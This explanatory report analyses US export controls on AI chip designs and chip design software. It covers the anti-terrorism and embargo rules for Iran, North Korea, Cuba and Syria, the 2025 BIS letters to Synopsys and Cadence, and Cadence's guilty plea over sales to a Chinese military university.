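Each anti-terrorism section in part 742 covers one country and requires a license to send it items controlled for anti-terrorism reasons. The embargoes in part 746 are broader because they also cover items that BIS does not list. Cuba has no section in part 742, but § 746.2 requires a license to send it nearly anything subject to the EAR.

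The anti-terrorism control does not apply to the H200's unpublished user manual, which is classified as EAR99. The control is imposed through entries on the Commerce Control List, and EAR99 items have no entry. Nvidia would still need a license to send the manual to North Korea, because § 746.4 exempts only food and medicine.

### State sponsors of terrorism

The control is based on the State Department's power to designate governments that have repeatedly supported international terrorism. Only Cuba, Iran and North Korea remain on the list, according to Anadolu Agency's *What Syria's removal from US terrorism list means*.

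Under the Export Control Reform Act, exporters need a license to send a designated country any item that could contribute significantly to its military potential or help it support terrorism. The Commerce and State Departments must notify Congress 30 days before BIS grants a license. For less important items, BIS requires licenses under its general foreign policy powers and does not have to notify Congress. In its regulations, BIS still attributes these controls to sections 6(j) and 6(a), respectively, of the Export Administration Act of 1979, a law that Congress mostly repealed in 2018.

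The complete design of an H200 would almost certainly count as a significant contribution, so BIS would have to notify Congress before licensing its export to North Korea. This requirement does not apply to China, so the H200 licenses for Chinese buyers did not trigger it, and a license to send the chip's circuit code there would not either.

License requirements can outlast a country's designation as a state sponsor of terrorism. North Korea was off the list from 2008 to 2017, and Cuba from 2015 to 2021, but exporters needed licenses for both throughout. Syria is now in the same position.

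### How BIS and the Treasury review applications

For Iran, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs a separate trade embargo, makes the main decision. If OFAC authorizes an export, the exporter does not need a second license from BIS. The EAR provide case-by-case review for humanitarian transactions and the safety of civil aircraft. Applications for other purposes, which would include exporting a chip layout, generally fail.

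BIS itself licenses exports to Cuba, under a general policy of denial. The exceptions are for things like medicine and telecommunications, and none of them covers an AI chip design.

BIS generally denies applications to export weapons-related items and luxury goods to North Korea but reviews many others case by case. The H200's files, which carry no national security control, might not fall into any of the categories that BIS generally denies. But the regional stability policy sets a presumption of denial for D:5 countries, including North Korea, and an application has to pass every policy that applies. An application to send the files would therefore face a presumption of denial, though BIS would surely refuse it even without one.

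### Syria after its removal from the list

The controls on Syria have changed the most. The State Department's first list of state sponsors of terrorism, issued in December 1979, named Iraq, Libya, South Yemen and Syria. By August 2026 Syria was the only one of those original countries still on the list, according to Bourse & Bazaar Foundation's *U.S. Removes Last Major Legal Barrier to Syria's Economic Reintegration* (2026). From 2004, under an act of Congress aimed at Syria, BIS had a general policy of denying license applications, but it reviewed them case by case in some categories that the president had exempted.

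The Assad government fell in December 2024, and in June 2025 President Trump ended the Treasury's Syria sanctions program. In September 2025, BIS created the license exception Syria Peace and Prosperity for EAR99 items, so Nvidia can now send the H200 manual to Damascus without applying for a license. BIS presumes approval for exports that support civil services such as water, power and telecommunications, and reviews other listed items case by case. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Syria* notes that Syria stayed in Country Group E:1, the group for state sponsors of terrorism, and that other EAR policies continued to apply.

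The 2025 rule replaced a general policy of denial for the H200's files with case-by-case review under the Syrian rules. The regional stability policy still presumed denial, so Nvidia's chances of approval did not really improve.

On 8 July 2026 Trump notified Congress that he intended to end Syria's designation as a state sponsor of terrorism, which started a 45-day review. Congress did not block the move, and the State Department rescinded the designation on 24 August. *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026), issued by OFAC and the State and Commerce Departments, said that further changes to the EAR were "expected". On 16 October Steptoe's *Important ITAR Update For Syria* (2026) reported that BIS had not yet made them, and BIS appears not to have done so by early December. Syria therefore remains under the anti-terrorism control.

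The duty to notify Congress probably ended when the designation did, because the statute imposes it only for designated countries. Even before then, it did not cover every export. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues Rule to Ease Syria Export Controls Expand License Exceptions* (2025) quotes BIS as saying that items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons "generally will not trigger this requirement".

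Another change could matter more for chips. On 1 October the State Department removed Syria from its list of countries to which it denies arms exports. BIS bases Country Group D:5 on that list, and under a note to the country groups the State Department's list prevails if the two differ. Steptoe's *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026) counted Syria in D:5 in August, before the removal. Syria may have left the group in October even though BIS has not edited its table.

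If so, the chip rules would cover Syria only through D:4, the missile group. For an H200 design going to a Syrian company, the regional stability policy would change from a presumption of denial to a presumption of approval, the same as for Saudi Arabia. The anti-terrorism rules, which call for case-by-case review, would then be stricter and would decide the application. BIS can hardly have intended to presume approval for Syria, and an exporter should not count on it.

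### The H200's design goes to Tehran

Suppose Nvidia's sales office proposes emailing the H200's architecture specification, circuit code and layout to a company in Tehran. Three sets of rules stand in the way:

| Rule | Why it applies | Who decides | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury embargo | An American company is exporting to Iran | OFAC | Refusal |
| Anti-terrorism control, § 742.8 | 3E001 carries AT Column 1 | OFAC, in place of BIS | Refusal |
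| Regional stability control, § 742.6 | Iran is in D:5 | OFAC, in place of BIS | Refusal |

The embargo covers practically any American export to Iran, so it applies to the files regardless of the chip's performance or the reasons for control in 3E001. If Nvidia sent them anyway, prosecutors could charge it under the Export Control Reform Act and the statute behind the Treasury's sanctions. Both allow up to 20 years in prison for individuals who willfully violate them.

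Because the controls overlap, exports would stay restricted if a political change removed one of them. If a peace agreement led the Treasury to lift its embargo on Iran, Nvidia would still need a license from BIS under § 742.8. If the State Department then ended Iran's designation and BIS dropped the anti-terrorism control, the regional stability control would remain, with its presumption of denial. Something similar has happened with Syria, where the Treasury program ended in 2025 and the designation ended in 2026, but both BIS controls are still in place.

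The overlap also matters when a foreign company sends the files. The German engineering firm that lawfully received the H200's layout could forward it to Tehran without any American taking part. The Treasury's rules apply to a foreign company's reexport of American technology mainly when another US regulation already requires a license to send that technology to Iran. Both BIS controls require such a license for the H200's layout.

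### Technology for a chip just below the thresholds

Suppose a startup in Texas designs a weaker AI chip that performs 187 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 187 × 8 = 1,496, below the 1,600 at which 3A090 can begin to apply. The chip instead falls under 3A991.p, which covers chips with at least 8 trillion operations per second, and the technology for it falls under 3E991. Both entries carry only the anti-terrorism control.

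This example assumes that the startup designed the chip itself, as a fixed array of multipliers. A tensor core licensed from Nvidia would still fall under 3E001. Most AI chips also have programmable cores, which might bring part of the design under 3E002 and so require a license for China.

| Startup sends the design to | License? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company in Iran or North Korea | Yes | Anti-terrorism control and embargo |
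| A company in Syria | Yes, until BIS changes its rules | Anti-terrorism control and § 746.9 |
| A company in Cuba | Yes | Embargo |
| A company in Russia | Yes | Sanctions that cover every listed item |
| A phone maker in China | No | No rule applies |
| A Chinese company on the Entity List | Usually | End-user rule |
| A military end user in China | Yes | End-use and end-user rule |
| A Chinese plant that makes advanced chips | Yes | End-use rule |

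Exports to Russia require a license, although the State Department has never designated it a state sponsor of terrorism. After the invasion of Ukraine, BIS wrote separate sanctions in § 746.8 that have much the same effect as the anti-terrorism control.

China and Iran are both in D:5, but the rules treat them very differently below the thresholds. The startup can email its complete layout to the Chinese phone maker without filing an application or a report with BIS, and the phone maker can have any number of chips made from the layout.

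The last row is the easiest to overlook. Under § 744.23, an exporter needs a license for any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if it knows the item will be used to develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant that makes advanced ones. The startup could send its layout to the phone maker without a license but would need one to send the same file to an advanced SMIC plant for manufacture. If it knew the phone maker would pass the file to that plant, it would also need a license to send the file to the phone maker.

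Servers are divided the same way. The eCFR puts a server built around the startup's chip under 4A994.l, its software under 4D994 and its technology under 4E992. None of the three entries carries a regional stability control.

### Why the control covers the entire entry

BIS includes the anti-terrorism control in nearly every entry, even when a regional stability control already covers the same countries. There are practical reasons for doing so.

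The regional stability control depends on performance figures and country lists that BIS has rewritten several times since 2022. The anti-terrorism control has not changed in that time, so a drafting mistake in the chip rules could not by itself allow exports to Iran. It does not protect against a mistake that affects only China.

According to Steptoe, a foreign-made item going to most countries comes under the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, but the limit is 10% for countries in Group E:1. Content counts as controlled only if it would need a license for the destination. For example, a Taiwanese company might sell a $1,000 circuit board containing $150 of American chips that carry only the anti-terrorism control. The company would need a license to send the board to Iran because the chips count and exceed the 10% limit, whereas they would not count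 if the board were going to China.

The Treasury's embargo depends on the line in a similar way. If the German firm forwarded the Texas startup's design to Tehran, the Treasury's rules would cover that reexport only because the anti-terrorism control on 3E991 separately requires a license. Without that control, the embargo would apply mostly to Americans sending such technology and leave foreign companies free to pass it on.

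The control's weakness is that it depends on the destination of each transfer, even when the technology is likely to be passed on. The Chinese phone maker received the startup's design lawfully. It would break American law by emailing the file to Iran without a license, but BIS has little chance of noticing, and the phone maker may not care. BIS could make this harder by also requiring a license to send 3E991 technology to China. That would put a very large amount of ordinary electronics trade under license to keep mid-range designs from a few countries that can get similar ones from Chinese companies anyway.

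## Chip design tools: general software under the anti-terrorism control

The Chinese phone maker that can receive the Texas startup's layout without a license can usually also buy the software to draw its own. Three companies sell most of that software: Synopsys and Cadence, both based in California, and Siemens EDA, the German-owned successor to the American company Mentor Graphics. For most of their tools, the control list imposes only the anti-terrorism control, which does not apply to China.

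### From specification to layout

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software, hardware and services that engineers use to design chips and check the designs. Engineers need EDA because modern chips have too many transistors to place by hand; the H200 has 80 billion.

Engineers first write circuit code from the architecture specification, and a simulator runs it on test cases to find mistakes. Simulating a whole processor is very slow, so vendors also sell emulators, cabinets of special hardware that imitate the unfinished chip. A synthesis tool then converts the code into a list of logic gates and connections, choosing the gates from a library made for the foundry's process. A place-and-route tool gives each gate a position and draws the wires.

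Other tools check the result. At the H200's clock rate of 1.83 gigahertz, a signal has about 0.55 billionths of a second to get from one storage element to the next. If a path is too slow, the software moves or enlarges gates and checks again. The last programs compare the layout with the foundry's rules and the original circuit. The engineers then have a layout file, often in a format called GDSII.

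Vendors also license ready-made pieces of design, such as memory interfaces, which the industry calls design IP. BIS classifies these as technology.

### Why general tools fall outside the AI chip entry

A synthesis tool that Nvidia uses to design the H200 works equally well for a washing machine chip, and its vendor wrote it for both kinds of chip, so one of the releases from 3D001 normally applies.

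General chip design tools usually fall under 3D991, which in the eCFR text of August 2026 covers software specially designed for developing ordinary 3A991 chips. 3D991 software is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. Emulators fall under 3B991.b.2.c and are controlled for the same reason.

BIS applies one definition of "specially designed" to every entry that uses the phrase. Read literally, the releases in that definition that free a tool from 3D001 could also free it from 3D991 and make it EAR99. Some design software is labeled 3D991 and some EAR99. The difference seldom affects civilian customers in China, but it mattered in 2025, when BIS temporarily restricted 3D991 software there.

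Several entries cover more specialized tools:

| Entry | Design software for | Reasons for control |
|---|---|---|
| 3D991 | Ordinary chips | Anti-terrorism |
| 3D006 | Chips with gate-all-around transistors | National security (Column 2), anti-terrorism |
| 3D992.b | Joining several dies in one package | National security and regional stability (D:5 and Macau), anti-terrorism |
| 3D993.b | Multipatterning, which prints one layer in several exposures | Regional stability, anti-terrorism |

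The November rule concerned AI chips, servers and their associated software and technology, so it almost certainly left these entries alone.

BIS announced 3D006 in an August 2022 rule, Federal Register (2022), but delayed its start to take comments. The entry covers design tools for gate-all-around chips that are specially designed either to turn circuit code into a layout or to optimize power or timing. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that the market research firm TrendForce thought the control might hinder Chinese companies trying to reach 3-nanometer processes within three to five years.

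The vendors saw a problem with the wording because a modern place-and-route tool handles both fin and gate-all-around transistors, so it may not be "specially designed" for either. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022), Synopsys asked BIS to confirm that such tools could qualify for two of the releases in the definition of "specially designed", and joined Cadence and Siemens in asking how that definition applied. The current entry defines several technical terms but does not clarify how "specially designed" applies to these tools.

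The vendors' case has grown stronger now that phone processors with gate-all-around transistors are in production. A vendor could argue that a tool used on these processors qualifies for the release for products in production, so 3D006 no longer covers it. BIS would probably resist, because accepting this argument would leave very little software in the entry.

BIS worded the 2024 entries differently. Entry 3D992.b covers tools "designed for" joining dies, and 3D993.b covers tools "designed or modified for" multipatterning. Neither paragraph contains the term "specially designed", so the releases do not apply. The Shenzhen designer could buy most of its tools without a license, but would probably need one for the tool that plans the package, because an H200 combines a logic die with six memory stacks in one package.

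The customer's plans also matter. At a June webinar of the ESD Alliance (2026), the design tool vendors' trade group, lawyers explained that § 744.23 requires a license for any design software subject to the EAR if the vendor knows the customer will use it to design an "advanced-node" chip (for logic, roughly 16 or 14 nanometers and below) for production in China. That rule alone would not cover a Shenzhen company planning to use TSMC. But the lawyers also described § 744.23 more broadly, as covering software for developing advanced computing items, so a vendor that knew its customer was designing an H200-class chip should not assume that using a foundry outside China removes the need for a license.

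### The letters of May 2025

In 2025 BIS briefly required a license for nearly all of this trade without changing the control list. On 23 May it informed Cadence that exports of 3D991 design software and 3E991 technology needed a license if any party was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. According to the company's filing, quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*, BIS had found an "unacceptable risk" of military use or diversion.

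According to Schnitger Corporation's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025), Siemens said that BIS had informed the industry that day. Synopsys had heard nothing, as its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, told analysts when he presented the company's results. Synopsys received a letter on 29 May, after releasing the results, and suspended its financial guidance the same day (Synopsys, 2025). Trivium China's *Synopsys halts China sales amid uncertainty over EDA export controls* (2025) reported that the company also stopped sales in China while it was still unclear exactly what the restrictions covered.

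BIS used "is informed" letters, which the EAR lets it send to individual companies to tell them that certain exports need a license. Ignoring a letter violates the EAR. The requirement applies only to companies that receive one, so a small American vendor without a letter could have kept selling. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that such letters had traditionally named particular customers or destinations of concern, but these treated every company in China as a diversion risk. BIS had used a similar letter in April to stop Nvidia's sales of the H20, a weaker AI chip made for China.

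Chinese customers could keep using software they had already installed, but the vendors could not send them updates or patches. According to Cadence, the letter it received did not cover emulators or EAR99 software.

The letters threatened a significant part of the vendors' revenue. Jacobs reports in *Trump blocks China from key semiconductor design software* that China provided about 16% of Synopsys's revenue in fiscal 2024, or almost $1 billion, and about 12% of Cadence's. Synopsys's shares fell by 9.6% and Cadence's by 10.7% after the first reports.

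Synopsys (2025) announced that BIS had rescinded the requirement on 2 July with immediate effect. Cadence received the same notice and began restoring its customers' access, according to TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*. The requirement had lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys.

The withdrawal was part of a trade deal. China had restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets. In June, negotiators agreed that China would resume approving those exports and the United States would lift some of its own measures. Kirkland & Ellis had described the letters as part of an effort to gain leverage in the dispute and suggested that an easing of tensions might end them.

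This history weakens the reason BIS gave in May. By July the agency no longer required licenses, although neither the software nor the customers had changed. Either the risk of military use was unacceptable and BIS gave up a security measure in exchange for minerals, or the risk was tolerable and the finding was mainly a legal basis for applying pressure. The second seems more likely, though the United States also badly needed the minerals, partly for its own weapons.

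### Cadence and the military university

On 28 July, less than four weeks after BIS withdrew the letters, the Justice Department announced that Cadence had agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. The customer was the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which reports to China's Central Military Commission. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because it built its TianHe supercomputers with American components, and the agency believed the machines were used in work on nuclear explosions.

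From then on, the university needed a license to receive anything subject to the EAR. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary went on supplying it until September 2020 under the name Central South CAD Center. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 transactions:

| What Cadence supplied | Entry | Period | Transactions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, sold | 3B991.b.2.c | December 2016 to June 2020 | 10 | $22.0 million |
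| Design IP | 3E991 | September 2015 to June 2020 | 7 | $10.8 million |
| Hardware and related software, lent | Mainly 3B991.b.2.c | April 2018 to September 2020 | 22 | $9.9 million |
| Software, sold | 3D991 or EAR99 | December 2016 to June 2020 | 17 | $2.6 million |
| Total | | | 56 | $45.3 million |

Under the control list alone, a nearby civilian chip designer could have bought everything in the table without a license. Software sold separately made up only 6% of the value, and hardware about 70%.

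There was strong evidence that Cadence employees knew who the customer was. Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing on the day it happened, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. A few months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use only the alias in English, because "the subject [was] too sensitive". The street address in Cadence's customer database did not exist, but it closely resembled one on the university's campus, where technicians installed the equipment. In 2020 a credit manager said there was "literally nothing" about the customer in English, and Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of goods to it.

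In September 2020, while making extra checks after BIS changed its rules on military end users, Cadence's American lawyers discovered the connection and stopped the account. The company then agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that one employee called "the same customer". Cadence transferred software and design IP to Phytium until February 2021, two months before BIS put Phytium on the Entity List too.

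The order also covers downloads by three other listed companies, Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron. Cadence had closed their accounts, but gaps in its systems let them download software between 2016 and 2021. They did not receive the license keys needed to use most of it. In December 2024 BIS confirmed that such keys are subject to the same controls as the software they unlock.

Cadence's penalties overlapped, because each agency credited part of what the company paid the other:

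- BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million.
- The Justice Department's criminal penalties came to $117.8 million. According to U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), this consisted of a fine of $72.5 million, which was 20% below the maximum, and forfeiture of the $45.3 million.
- After the credits, Cadence owed about $140.6 million, or roughly three times the value of the goods.

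Cadence also accepted three years' probation and two audits of its export compliance, with reports due in March 2027 and March 2028.

Selling software that the control list barely restricts can therefore bring severe penalties if the buyer is on the Entity List. But the rule depends on the vendor recognizing the customer, and Cadence took more than five years to act on an alias that its sales staff had helped maintain. A front company with a real address and no engineers working on a military campus would be much harder to spot.

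### Whether to restrict the tools for all of China

The main argument for a general restriction is that so few companies supply the tools. Jacobs, citing the Financial Times, puts the three vendors' share of the Chinese market at about 80%, while Schnitger Corporation, citing Reuters, puts it at more than 70%. Foundries also certify particular versions of the tools for each new process, so a designer who cannot get updates falls behind even if the old copy still runs. Evertiq's *U.S. imposes new export restrictions on chip design software to China* (2025) reports that a former Commerce Department official called the tools "the true choke point". The official said the government had discussed such limits since the first Trump administration but had dismissed them as too extreme.

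Opponents argue that a restriction would end the dependence on American tools that makes it effective. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025) argues that the controls push China to develop its own design tools and services, which ultimately undermines American leadership. Investors seem to have agreed in May 2025, when shares in the Chinese tool makers Empyrean, Primarius and Semitronix rose by more than 10%. China's government funds such companies. *China steps up protection for chip designs in revised regulations* (The Straits Times) reports that China's chip industry has accelerated work on domestic alternatives, and that officials have considered restricting the overseas production of advanced chips based on Chinese designs. Such a restriction could do more than the American rule does to stop the Shenzhen company from sending its layout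 to TSMC.

It is unclear how much revenue the restrictions cost Synopsys. Its sales in China fell 22% in fiscal 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *What Synopsys, Inc. told the SEC could break it*. But Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs* reports that they were already down 29% in the quarter before the letters, so the letters cannot explain the whole fall. In September 2025 the company reported quarterly revenue of $1.74 billion, below the $1.77 billion that analysts expected, and SiliconANGLE blamed the restrictions in its headline, *Shares of Synopsys crater after export restrictions derail China sales* (2025). Ghazi gave DIGITIMES three reasons for the weakness in design IP, including trouble at a major foundry customer. He said that the restrictions, although brief, had made Chinese customers hesitate over long-term investments. This may be the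 most lasting damage, because customers choosing tools for the next five years have to consider the possibility of another letter.

For chips like the H200, a general restriction would add fairly little. TSMC already needs a license to deliver such a chip to a Chinese company, and vendors already need one if they know a customer is designing an advanced chip for production in China. A general restriction would mainly help against customers who lie about their purpose, since BIS would see every sale regardless of what the vendor knew. But it would also require licenses for tools used to design ordinary phone and appliance chips, and give every Chinese chip designer a reason to buy from Empyrean. Narrow entries such as 3D992.b seem better, at least while Chinese tools remain behind.

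In 2026 the government has not revived the general restriction. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 22 export control bills on 22 April, many of them unanimously. According to the ESD Alliance webinar's summary, the bills before Congress deal with enforcement, the tracing of goods, remote access and AI chips. The summary did not mention a general limit on design tools. The industry association SEMI is lobbying for narrow controls shared with allies.

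The proposal most likely to affect the tools is to regulate remote access. Vendors increasingly run their software on their own servers, and the lawyers at the webinar said that providing software as an online service does not inherently involve an export, although downloading the program or the resulting design may. A Chinese engineer could therefore use a 3D006 tool on a server in California without the vendor exporting the tool. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would let BIS regulate such remote use.

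The trade truce with China runs until 10 January 2027. If it lapses, BIS could require licenses for the tools as it did in 2025, by sending a few letters and without a new law.
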